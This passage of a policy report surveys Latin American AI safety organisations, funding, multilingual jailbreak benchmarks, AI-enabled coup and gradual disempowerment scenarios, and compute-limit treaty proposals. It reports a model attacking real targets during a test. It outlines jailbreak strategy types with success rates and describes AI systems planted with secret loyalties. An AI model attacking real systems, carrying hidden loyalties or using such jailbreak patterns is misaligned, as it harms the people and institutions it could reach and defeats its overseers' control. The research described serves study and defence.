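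Latin American governments cannot yet influence the rules that AI developers set for themselves. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model. No Latin American company was among them, and no Latin American regulator has a right to see how the companies apply the thresholds. The next day, Chilean and Mexican ministers signed a statement that acknowledged developers' "particular responsibility" for the safety of their systems, but the ministers had no way to check whether developers were meeting it.

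## Spanish and Portuguese speakers who take catastrophic AI risk seriously

No Latin American government runs an AI safety institute, so a few small organisations, the oldest dating from 2022, do most of the region's work on catastrophic AI risk. Many of the people in them share the critics' complaints about dependence and exclusion. The Spanish-language paper *Alineación de la Inteligencia Artificial*, for example, treats alignment as an urgent global problem but also discusses technological dependence and imported algorithmic biases.

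### Who they are

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) has worked since February 2023 to connect officials in Spanish-speaking countries with experts on global risks. It is based in Spain but does much of its research on Latin America. Its main report on the region, *América Latina y los riesgos catastróficos globales*, covers AI, biological risks and an abrupt loss of sunlight, which a nuclear war could cause. Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, wrote the foreword to the 2024 edition.

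Much of ORCG's AI work that year concerned Europe. Its staff helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models and recommended using Europe's public supercomputers for safety research and model evaluation. In Latin America, ORCG worked more on pandemics and food. It surveyed biosafety professionals in nine countries, who mainly asked for training and stronger regulation.

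The largest group in the region is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), founded in 2024. Over 250 people belong to its WhatsApp community and more than 80 have taken its courses, according to BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*, an appeal to donors. BAISH also runs AISAR, a scholarship for technical safety research. Scholars work 20 hours a week for six months and receive $600 a month and a computing budget, according to BAISH's website. The stipend comes to about $7 an hour. Six people took part in the first round, in the second half of 2025, and the next has 15 places.

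BAISH's members have studied whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, and whether debates between AI systems can help humans supervise those systems. They have also tried to make tests of models' knowledge of chemical and biological weapons more reliable. Most of this research came out of short hackathons and academic workshops. BAISH has a sister project at the University of Buenos Aires, but no Latin American university seems to have a permanent, well-staffed laboratory for this kind of work.

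Other groups are smaller or newer. LANAIS, a regional network, launched in June 2025 to connect efforts that its founders considered isolated and underfunded. AI Safety Brazil works on risks from bias to catastrophe, and CEGIA, also Brazilian, brings safety questions into debates about regulation. In June 2026, AI Safety México ran local hubs for a weekend hackathon organised by the research group Apart.

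Another hub met in Bogotá. Its main organiser, Gelves (2026), reported in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that Colombian teams took the top three places in Latin America. Fourteen of the 16 participants who answered his survey said they were now trying to move into safety work, though he advises readers to treat this figure with caution. The hub had 179 applicants and cost $104 per participant, so Gelves concluded that the main constraint was organisers' time, not talent or money.

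Two of the best-known programmes have already closed: Condor Camp, which Brazilians founded to bring students into the field, and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a private university in Mexico City. Some of the region's most experienced people in the field work abroad, including the Brazilian Renan Araújo, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in the United States, and the Peruvian Clarissa Rios Rojas, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

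### Why Latin America should care

The case these groups make has four main premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would not stop at borders.
2. Latin America is exposed to one but has little say over the models that might cause it.
3. Safeguards work less well in the region's languages.
4. Middle powers, meaning countries with some diplomatic weight but no frontier developers, can still shape international agreements.

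They conclude that the region needs its own experts and institutions for catastrophic risk.

ORCG argues for the first premise in its theory of change on the grounds that most global risks can begin anywhere, so prevention has to be a joint effort, and that no country can protect all of humanity, so each must prepare to protect its own citizens. This argument works well for pandemics, which can start in any city. It works less well for loss of control over frontier AI, which would probably begin with a model built in the United States or China, where Latin American governments can do little to prevent it. They can do more to prepare, which can greatly reduce the damage a global catastrophe does at home. ORCG's research on nuclear winter, for example, found that Argentina could avoid famine by adapting its food system in time, and could keep exporting food to its neighbours.

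Brazil's government disputes part of the second premise. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at exploiting security flaws to release to the public. Two months later Danielle Ayres, who directs information security in the Brazilian president's security office, said that Brazil was watching such systems closely but did not consider itself in a fragile position. She told Lacombe (2026), in *Brasil não é Estado frágil diante de ameaças digitais*, that the main challenge was keeping defences up to date as the technology changed.

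An official in her post has good reason to sound confident, but later news weakens that reason. Queiroz (2026) reported in November, in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*, that the federal government runs more than 300 AI systems in 78 public bodies and is developing another 600. Some of the systems in development will be able to change official records during a conversation with a citizen. The government admits that it has not catalogued all its databases, and it cannot properly defend those it doesn't know exist. Brazil had no vote on whether Anthropic should build Mythos, but it can still catalogue its databases, so it is responsible for part of its exposure.

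ORCG supports its claim about middle powers by pointing to the region's diplomatic tradition, technical talent and ability to pass influential laws. It adds that the region might attract large data centres and be where some dangers to society first appear. Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, wants governments to design rules for their own circumstances and give safety a larger place in them.

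The region's campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons supports this premise, but frontier AI is a harder case. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026), a report on catastrophic risk from the Geneva Graduate Institute, describes binding regional agreements as unlikely in Latin America because of political uncertainty, fragmented institutions, scarce resources and dependence on foreign technology companies. It presents training, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary of risks as more promising, because governments can cooperate on these without revealing sensitive technical details. That is a modest role, but incident reports could be valuable. For example, if a model broke into a hospital network in Lima, officials in Bogotá would want to know the same day.

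### Do safeguards fail in other languages?

The premise about language sounds plausible because developers do much of their safety training in English. A model that has learned to refuse a dangerous request in English might answer it in Guaraní. If so, criminals could use the region's languages to get around the safeguards, and the harm would extend beyond the region.

The evidence from recent models is mixed. *TukaBench* (2026) tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, in English and seven African languages. Jailbreaks against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded more often in all seven languages than in English, with rates of 16.3% in Yoruba and 9.3% in English. The opposite was true of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, where 19.8% of attacks succeeded in English, compared with 10.5% in Yoruba and 8.2% in Igbo.

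A low attack success rate does not always mean that a safeguard worked. In English, xAI's Grok-4.3 refused 73.2% of the attacks and 23.6% succeeded, leaving about 3% that were neither refused nor successful. In Amharic, it refused only 54.2% and 18.4% succeeded, leaving more than a quarter that were neither. Some of these may have been poor answers. If so, a model that becomes more fluent in Amharic could also become more dangerous in it, unless its safety training improves too.

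Spanish and Portuguese are far better represented in training data than these African languages, so their gap is probably smaller. Quechua and Guaraní may be closer to the African cases, but there seems to be no jailbreak test in any Indigenous language of the Americas. *Lumen-bench* (2026) at least includes both of the region's main languages. Its unethical but ordinary-looking workplace requests were written in Portuguese, then translated by a Claude model into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. It scores what a model does with its software tools rather than what it writes, which makes it a better test of AI agents, since an agent could express disapproval and carry out the request anyway.

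### MiJaBench

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) describes MiJaBench (Minority Jailbreaking Benchmark), the largest safety test to come out of the region. The team built it at the Federal University of Goiás in central Brazil to test whether models protect every group equally well. Earlier tests usually combined all attacks on minorities into a single "hate" score, which can hide large differences between groups.

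They started with hateful statements from two existing collections, one in English and one in Portuguese. They did not translate the statements, because an insult can lose its meaning in translation. For example, a remark about watermelons can be a racial slur in American English but is not offensive in Portuguese. They drew 2,000 statements for each target group, with 13 groups in English and nine in Portuguese. Some groups appear in both, so there are 16 in all.

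A Chinese model, Qwen-3-235B, then combined each statement with a scenario, such as a history lesson or a science-fiction story, and one of four jailbreak strategies. The first gives the target model a fictional character to play. The second disguises the request, for example as computer data or in a rarely used language. The third breaks the request into small logical steps, and the fourth presents the hateful claim as a reasoning exercise. The prompts take the claim as given so that a polite correction is not enough. After discarding 39 faulty prompts, the researchers had 43,961 left.

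They ran every prompt on 14 models. Twelve were open models from Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, with about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The other two were commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. That produced 615,454 answers, too many for people to read, so three AI models voted on whether each answer was safe. Their majority verdict agreed with human experts on 90.5% of a sample of 2,112 answers.

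The main measure is the defence rate, the share of attacks a model resists. Within a single model, it varied by up to 42 percentage points depending only on which group the attack targeted. For each group that appears in both languages, the table shows how many percentage points the group's rate was above or below the average for that language.

| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
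| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| Native peoples (of the US or Brazil) | −2.10 | −1.13 |
| Disabled people | −8.05 | −4.07 |

In both English and Portuguese, models resisted attacks on Black people best and attacks on disabled people worst. The gap between those two groups was about 20 points in English but only nine in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues think safety training reflects the prejudices that Americans discuss most, and that this pattern is weaker in Portuguese. For instance, models protected Mexicans much better than Chinese people, although both are frequent targets of xenophobia. Part of the difference between the languages may come from the test, which used a separate collection of hate speech for each language, covering different groups.

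The table compares groups within each language against that language's own average, so it does not show that models are less safe in Portuguese. People who cite MiJaBench as evidence that safeguards weaken in the region's languages are using it for something it was not mainly designed to test.

Bigger models were not reliably fairer. In the Qwen family, the defence rate rose from 2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 16% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model's rate was 31% for attacks on Black people, but only 7% and 8% for attacks on people with mental and physical disabilities, respectively. Brito and colleagues describe this as scale increasing inequality. But the smallest model resisted too few attacks to show much inequality, and even the worst-protected groups did better with the larger model. Size alone does not explain how well a model resists attacks, since a one-billion-parameter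 Llama model resisted 36% of them, compared with 28% for GPT-4o mini.

The choice of strategy mattered too. Models resisted about 39% of disguised requests but only about 7% of those presented as exercises in reasoning.

The researchers also tried to fix the problem by training the small Llama model to prefer Gemini's refusals to its own harmful answers, leaving out every example about Native Americans. Its defence rate on attacks against Native Americans still rose from 32% to 73%. In a second trial they left out the reasoning strategy, and the defence rate against that strategy rose from 6% to 39%. The model had evidently learned something more general than a list of protected groups. It might also have learned to refuse too much, which the researchers could not check because their test contains no harmless requests.

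### Discrimination or catastrophe?

MiJaBench measures discrimination by prompting models for hate speech. It does not test whether they will help create a pathogen or resist being switched off. Critics who put present harms first can cite it as evidence that companies' idea of safety follows American priorities. The models protected Black people best, which does not fit every version of this argument, but the ranking supports the complaint that somebody else decided whom to protect.

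People worried about catastrophe can also use MiJaBench, because frontier-safety teams use the same method to test for dangerous requests. If a model refuses to insult one group but will insult another in the same words, it may have memorised particular warnings without learning what makes a request harmful. A model with the same weakness might refuse a request for a famous nerve agent but answer one about a lesser-known related compound. This is only a hypothesis, but it is worth testing. Developers often add separate filters for biological and chemical weapons, and the models in MiJaBench were small or already old by late 2026. The results also concern only misuse and provide almost no evidence about loss of control.

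### Work at home or go abroad?

Some Brazilians in the field describe work like MiJaBench as *antropofagia*, or cultural cannibalism. The term comes from Brazilian modernists of the 1920s, who argued that artists should devour European culture and turn it into something of their own, rather than copy or reject it. Oswald de Andrade, their leading figure, summed up the idea as "Tupi or not Tupi", a pun on *Hamlet* and the name of an Indigenous people. In AI safety, it means adapting foreign methods rather than sending all the region's talent to foreign laboratories or building a separate Latin American version of everything. The researchers in Goiás applied jailbreak testing, a method developed mostly in the North, to Brazilian groups and Brazilian Portuguese.

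The comparison fits MiJaBench quite well, since foreign developers could use its data to improve their models. It fits the region's AI legislation less well because, on this view, legislators have copied a lot without adapting much of it. Most of the region's AI bills borrow their risk categories from the European Union but leave out its rules for the most capable models.

Others working on AI risk in Brazil and Chile are less enthusiastic. They find the local debate unfocused because it mixes regulation, disinformation and industrial strategy, and they find it unclear what the government wants. One reply is that people tend to prefer projects in their own country even when the case for the projects' impact is weak, and that most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain or the European Union.

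This is hard to dispute for somebody who wants to work on loss of control, because the models, the computing power and most of the senior researchers are elsewhere. BAISH's own record supports it too, since the group says it helped place at least five members in full-time safety jobs, and the employers it names, Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research, are all foreign. Some of those members may still live in Buenos Aires, as such jobs are often remote. The reply is weaker for work that depends on knowing a place. A researcher in London is unlikely to notice that a safeguard fails in Paraguayan Guaraní, or to persuade a minister in Asunción to act on it. If every experienced person leaves, nobody will be left to train the next group, and BAISH already names a lack of senior people as one of its main limits.

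### A safety institute for Brazil

Brazil has come closest to planning a public institution for this work. CEBRI and ITS Rio's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* proposes a body called AISO that would both promote useful applications of AI and study its risks. ITS Rio is a technology policy institute, and CEBRI is a foreign-policy think tank whose chairman emeritus is the dependency theorist Fernando Henrique Cardoso.

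AISO would carry out research, write technical guidelines and connect Brazilian organisations with safety institutes abroad. Experts from government, business, universities and civil society would govern it together, so that no single group could take it over. It would only advise, leaving regulation to others. To save money, it would adapt existing testing methods where possible.

The proposal also criticizes the first safety institutes. CEBRI repeats the complaint that they sometimes reduced safety to existential threats and so drew attention away from other problems, a form of the displacement claim. It also cites growing concern that talk of existential threats overestimates the risks. But when the planners consulted more than 40 foreign researchers and over 25 Brazilians, mostly officials, one recommendation was that AISO should stick to safety and risk, through "red lines" for uses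 of AI that nobody should permit.

An institute with no legal powers would have to rely on companies to let it test their models. Britain's institute also lacks regulatory powers, yet it found Claude Mythos 5 attacking real targets during a test. However, the British institute has a large budget and close relations with the leading developers, and Brazil would have to secure both. The proposal may still be sound, but Microsoft paid for part of it, and a company that sells AI has an obvious reason to prefer an adviser to a regulator.

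Official plans have moved slowly. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Brazil reportedly announced a safety institute focused on environmental uses of AI, but it does not seem to have opened one by December 2026. Brazil's AI plan also provides for a future national centre for algorithmic transparency and reliable AI. Inmetro, the federal agency for measurement and product standards, has the nearest existing body, an AI centre created by an order of 12 February 2025, according to Jornal do Sudoeste's *Inmetro cria seu próprio centro de inteligência artificial aplicada* (2025). The centre's mission is to let Brazilians use products containing AI safely, but Inmetro's *Artificial Intelligence Center*, a presentation of its plans, describes the work as driven by industry demand, and manufacturers are unlikely to ask for a study of loss of control.

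Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in 2024 that would create a national system of AI regulation and require companies to report serious incidents. IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026) explains that the data protection authority, which has since become a regulatory agency, would lead the system, and that a separate bill from Brazil's president would set up a Brazilian AI council. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, said the text was unfinished and made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026)). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections.

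Money does not seem to be the obstacle. In August 2026 Brazil's government announced R$2.5 billion for AI, including R$1 billion for a supercomputer and more than R$1.3 billion for advanced computing and chips, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026). Singapore's safety institute has a budget of about $7.5 million a year, so the supercomputer money alone could fund one of that size for many years.

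### Who pays

American philanthropists, most of them connected with effective altruism, pay for much of the region's work on catastrophic risk. The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. By one estimate it has given roughly $800,000 to build the field in Latin America. It also funded ORCG's AI Risk Explorer, and Longview Philanthropy supported ORCG's work on the European code of practice.

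BAISH lists four grants, which add up to $60,500.

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai | $27,000 |
| BlueDot Impact | $15,000 |
| Coefficient Giving | $12,500 |
| Kairos | $6,000 |

Critics can object that such groups promote a foreign agenda with foreign money. The objection has some force for BAISH, which wants to set up a think tank to advise Argentine politicians and is asking for donations to pay the person who would lead it. Voters would be right to ask who paid for that advice. Even if donors never interfere with a project, they decide which projects exist. ORCG said at the end of 2024 that it had funding for its AI work through 2025 but was short of money for other areas, including pandemics and food security. The people it surveyed in nine Latin American countries had asked for help with biosafety.

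Defenders of the funding can reply that almost nobody else has offered money. The national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico pay for AI research but have no identifiable budget for catastrophic risk. The sums are also small. São Paulo's facial recognition programme spends the equivalent of $800,000 in about two weeks. Foreign foundations support many of the region's digital-rights groups too, so foreign money is not a reason to distrust only one side. Neither the source of a grant nor the wealth of the pause letter's signatories settles whether the danger is real.

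Relying on so few donors has already done damage. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the effective altruist movement lost one of its largest sources of money, and groups in Latin America had to cancel outreach. It is unclear whether lost funding also explains the end of Condor Camp and the ITAM fellowship. The grants BAISH has received cannot be spent on salaries, so 16 volunteers run the organisation, and its directors donated the money for a part-time operations manager and some community managers. BAISH is now asking for $27,000 to employ the equivalent of one and a half people for six months.

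MiJaBench did not depend on these donors. Brazil's science ministry helped pay for it through a grant for research on digital humans at a university centre for immersive technologies.

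## Concentration of power as common ground

People in Latin America who work on catastrophic AI risk and those who criticise that work often agree that AI concentrates power, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. The differences matter when they choose a remedy.

### Three meanings of concentrated power

Concentration of power can mean that a few firms dominate a market and can set prices, buy rivals and decide what gets built. This concern motivates Cecilia Rikap's work on intellectual monopoly. Maroussia Lévesque, who teaches at Harvard, raised it at a forum in Buenos Aires, where she told El Cronista that the excessive power of a few technology companies had created an oligopoly that controls the development of AI.

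Concentration of power can also mean control of infrastructure that other states need. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of frontier AI computing, and developers in those two countries built the fifty highest-ranked models. Governments elsewhere can lose access when a foreign company changes its products or a foreign government changes its rules. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, by the consultant Guilherme Schneider, gives the example of a Latin American country that runs its power grid, ports or soya supply chain on a foreign cloud. In a diplomatic dispute, the country could lose the updates that keep those systems working.

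The third meaning is political and concerns a small group's ability to rule without broad consent. Its extreme case is the permanent world dictatorship that Nick Bostrom lists among existential risks.

Each kind of concentration can exist without the others. Fierce competition between Amazon, Microsoft and Google would weaken their hold on the cloud market, but Peru would still depend on American infrastructure. A government could also use locally made cameras to persecute its opponents without help from any foreign company.

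Latin American critics worry mostly about markets and infrastructure. In New Delhi, for example, President Lula spoke of domination by the few who control the algorithms. People in frontier safety worry more about rule without consent. Some in the region share that concern, including the Luminate director who warned in La Nación that governments could use AI against their opponents.

### How a small group could seize power

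In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research organisation, start from the fact that people who seize power need helpers, who can refuse. Brazil is a recent example. In September 2025 its Supreme Court convicted former president Jair Bolsonaro of plotting to stay in power after he lost the 2022 election. The commanders of the army and the air force at the time of the plot had testified that they refused to take part.

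Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. People running an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every security test and later turned on the government that bought them. Or a few executives or officials could keep the best models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and persuasion until nobody could stop them.

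Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid such uses, check models for hidden loyalties and share the strongest systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. The danger they describe depends on AI that can do most of what soldiers and officials do, and no government has such AI yet. But their argument gives countries that import technology another reason to worry about infrastructure. A Latin American army that buys autonomous drones abroad could hardly find a secret loyalty in them unless the seller let the army's engineers look inside.

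### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anybody plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, base this argument on six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence them through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because these systems need human work and thought.
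3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can use its wealth to influence policy, for example, and then use the policy to become wealthier.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

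Coffee illustrates the second claim. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it mainly for the pay, and their customers buy it with their own wages. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If companies replaced most workers with AI, households would lose wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces.

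Governments might change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. If it also had automated police, it would have less reason to fear protests.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in modern states. Unlike accumulative risk, gradual disempowerment can run its course without a final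 shock.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technology will keep advancing steadily while people lose influence. The challenge is fair, because a country whose consumers have no money and whose courts no longer work may struggle to keep building data centres.

Latin American history also casts doubt on the second claim. The silver mines of colonial Potosí depended on Indigenous labour, but the people forced to work there gained very little influence from this. Needing workers gave the mine owners a reason to keep them alive, but not to respect their wishes. Kulveit and colleagues say that a system can satisfy human preferences without being just, but Aníbal Quijano would probably have rejected even their first claim. Still, if being needed gave people only that minimal protection, losing it would leave them worse off.

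### Is it dependency by another name?

Some people in Brazil's AI safety community argue that gradual disempowerment and dependency are the same problem on different timescales. The two have much in common. A company knows when a ministry cannot easily leave its cloud, and can use that as leverage when the contract is up for renewal. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes economic power and power over the rules of AI as reinforcing each other, which resembles the fifth claim above. Schneider comes close to the same idea when he warns of "a gradual erosion of policy autonomy" as states rebuild their functions around foreign platforms.

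Acting alone is also difficult in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that give up some of AI's economic benefits to protect human influence could end up weaker than those that do not.

The differences become clearer when the coup scenario is included.

| | Dependency | Gradual disempowerment | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses power | Poorer countries, especially their workers | People everywhere, eventually including the rich | Everyone outside a small group |
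| Who gains it | Richer countries, their firms and some local partners | AI systems, or institutions that no person controls | The group |
| Why the losers cannot resist | They need the other side more than it needs them | The economy and the state no longer need them | The group no longer needs their cooperation |
| Can people undo it? | Sometimes, as South Korea did | "Effectively irreversible" | Perhaps not, if the group controls an automated army |

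In dependency theory, the stronger side still needs something from the weaker one. In Ruy Mauro Marini's account, employers underpay workers but still need their labour. An underpaid data labeller in Venezuela is dependent in this sense. She could in principle strike, because the company needs her work, but a strike would achieve nothing if a model learned to label the data itself.

Public ownership is another test of whether dependency and gradual disempowerment are the same process. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares demands for sovereign AI with the earlier fight for sovereign oil. Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976 and reduced foreign companies' control, but the state still relied largely on oil revenue. Suppose a Latin American government owned an AI company that replaced most of the country's workers. The country would depend less on Californian companies,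 but its citizens would have less influence over their own government. A remedy for dependency would therefore worsen gradual disempowerment. This outcome is not inevitable, since Venezuela remained a democracy for more than twenty years after nationalisation.

The two processes are therefore different, though one could make the other worse. Countries that already have little bargaining power would probably lose it sooner than the United States or China would.

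### Parallel positions

The region's AI safety groups and its critics of data colonialism do not seem to have issued a joint statement on concentrated power. Governments have produced something closer to a common text. On 18 April 2026, leaders and senior representatives met in Barcelona and agreed a declaration on defending democracy, which La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, published as *Cuarta Reunión de la Iniciativa "En Defensa de la Democracia"* (2026). It lists 22 countries as signatories. The Latin American ones are Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Guatemala, Mexico and Uruguay. Chile is not listed, although the signatories thanked its former president Gabriel Boric for helping to develop the initiative.

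The signatories "take note" of the growing concentration of influence and resources in the digital economy, including resources for developing AI. In diplomatic language, taking note commits nobody to act. They do promise to protect users and democratic resilience, and they set up a round table to exchange experience of digital regulation. They also urge countries to support centres for algorithmic transparency. They do not mention loss of control over AI or propose a limit on any company's size or computing power.

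A report on artificial general intelligence for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly covers the concerns of both camps. Casanueva Ojeda (2025), in *Situación global de las orientaciones y normativas para una IA segura*, summarises its warnings about uncontrollable AI and about concentrated power undermining democracy. The report's experts propose international certification, a UN convention and a study of whether to create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Casanueva Ojeda, at the University of Chile, also wants agreed risk thresholds and a fair distribution of benefits.

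The head of the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, chaired the panel that wrote the report. The network's Brazilian branch translated it as *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral* (2025). Casanueva is also linked to the network, so his support is weak evidence of wider Latin American interest.

Brazil's intelligence agency, ABIN, provides an independent example in its review of challenges for 2026. It wrote that competition for the lead in AI would have a lasting effect on relations between central and peripheral countries, the vocabulary of dependency theory. It also listed autonomous cyberattacks by AI agents among the year's five main challenges, evidently treating the two concerns as compatible.

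Others want middle powers to act together. Schneider favours flexible coalitions on single issues, and Lévesque recommends alliances among Global South countries. In *The Ethics of AI in Latin America*, Benedikter relates the region's use of AI to "active non-alignment", a policy of not siding automatically with either Washington or Beijing.

Such coalitions need common interests as well as a common complaint. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have not agreed on what a middle power is. In Schneider's own examples, Brazil becomes a regional centre for open models while Mexico uses AI to deepen its role in North American supply chains. Mexico would then have more to lose from a dispute with Washington.

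### Conflicts over remedies

The two camps disagree most plainly about open models. The organisations in the Globethics paper want countries to develop open models together from regional data, but say openness achieves little without computers, skilled people and money for maintenance. People worried about catastrophe reply that nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, and that a model that helps a hospital find flaws in its network will also help an extortionist find them.

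Restricting a model also has drawbacks. In *The Andean Protocol*, a paper from a one-author Argentine think tank, Cardozo (2026) says that Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos created a two-tier world. According to press reports that he could not confirm, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access by June 2026, and India was the only non-Western country among them. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that attackers keep nearly the same capability whatever the restrictions. A hospital in Lima could therefore face capable attackers without the best defensive tools.

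Letting trusted defenders in every region use the model would help that hospital without putting the model on the open internet. But Anthropic would still decide whom to trust, which is what the critics object to.

There is a similar conflict over computing power. The Globethics organisations want shared regional computers, partly paid for by frontier developers that profit from the region's data and markets, while many people in frontier safety want to limit large concentrations of chips. Schneider warns that export controls on chips can lock whole regions into one country's technology or push them into costly attempts at self-sufficiency.

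Competition policy divides people within each camp. Lévesque complained in Buenos Aires that companies were sacrificing safety in their fight for the market, but she also wants to use their rivalry to make them monitor one another. More entrants would leave each company with less power but might speed up the race. Strict licensing could slow it while protecting existing licence holders. Davidson and his co-authors face a related problem, because a single guarded project is harder to steal from but easier for its own leaders to abuse.

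Both camps have reason to support independent testing. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), whose title recalls Eduardo Galeano's history of the plunder of Latin America, discusses a $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation for health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries. The paper says such gifts could add a new layer of dependency, and recommends independent evaluation and open testing tools that work with any company's model.

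Cardozo proposes a Latin American institute to do such testing for $40–60 million a year. He argues convincingly that testing a model takes far less computing than training one, but his plan to fund the institute with lithium revenue would fall far short. He says 0.2% of the Chilean state's income from one lithium venture would cover the budget. By his own figures, that share would average less than $3 million a year.

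### Two nuclear precedents

Latin Americans have argued before about whether limits on a dangerous technology protect everyone or only preserve the lead of those who already have it. In the early 1970s, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a Brazilian diplomat and former foreign minister, argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty only preserved the lead of nuclear-armed countries. The 1968 treaty allowed only countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 to keep nuclear weapons. He called this a "freezing of world power" and said the treaty treated strong countries as responsible adults and weak ones as untrustworthy. Souza describes how Presidents Lula and Dilma Rousseff later used the same idea to demand reform of international institutions.

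Brazil stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1998, but the region's governments had already accepted nuclear limits of their own in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which they opened for signature in February 1967, more than a year before the global treaty. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, notes that Tlatelolco became a model for later nuclear-weapon-free zones. The treaty has its own agency, OPANAL, to ensure compliance. *Challenges 59 years after the Treaty of Tlatelolco*, an article from the Latin American social science network CLACSO, describes the treaty as an act in defence of regional sovereignty.

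Governments were slow to apply the limits even though they had chosen them themselves. Argentina and Brazil brought the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force only in 1994, and Cuba completed the nuclear-weapon-free zone in 2002. Brazil preferred the treaty partly because it read the text as allowing peaceful nuclear explosions.

No source seems to apply either Araújo Castro's argument or the Treaty of Tlatelolco to AI, although people often propose an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. His objection applies easily to any agreement that lets today's leaders keep an advantage and forbids others to catch up. Tlatelolco is harder to copy because a country can keep nuclear weapons off its territory but cannot rely on its border to stop a model in Texas from attacking a network in Bogotá. Latin American governments would also gain little by giving up frontier models they cannot build. They could more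 usefully agree on common inspections and a ban on certain uses, then ask outside powers to respect both, as Tlatelolco's protocols did.

### A computing limit with inspectors

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that shows where the two sides would agree and disagree. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods.

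The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that negotiators would count computing because nobody knows how to measure danger well enough.

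To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so inspectors would have time to notice. Governments would also restrict research that made training more efficient. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Countries that tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions and stronger measures.

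Latam-GPT shows how the limits would affect the region. Its developers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 297 billion tokens of regional text, which took about 1.2 × 10^23 operations by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is well below the threshold for the main ban. But *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals, reports that this one sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model. If the project counted as further training, it would slightly exceed that limit and the treaty would forbid it. The developers could keep using the underlying Llama model, but nobody could legally train a new one like it, because training Llama took about 6 × 10^24 operations.

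Neither camp has issued a joint response to the treaty, so the table gives their likely positions based on what they have asked for elsewhere.

| Part of the treaty | People focused on catastrophic risk | People focused on sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
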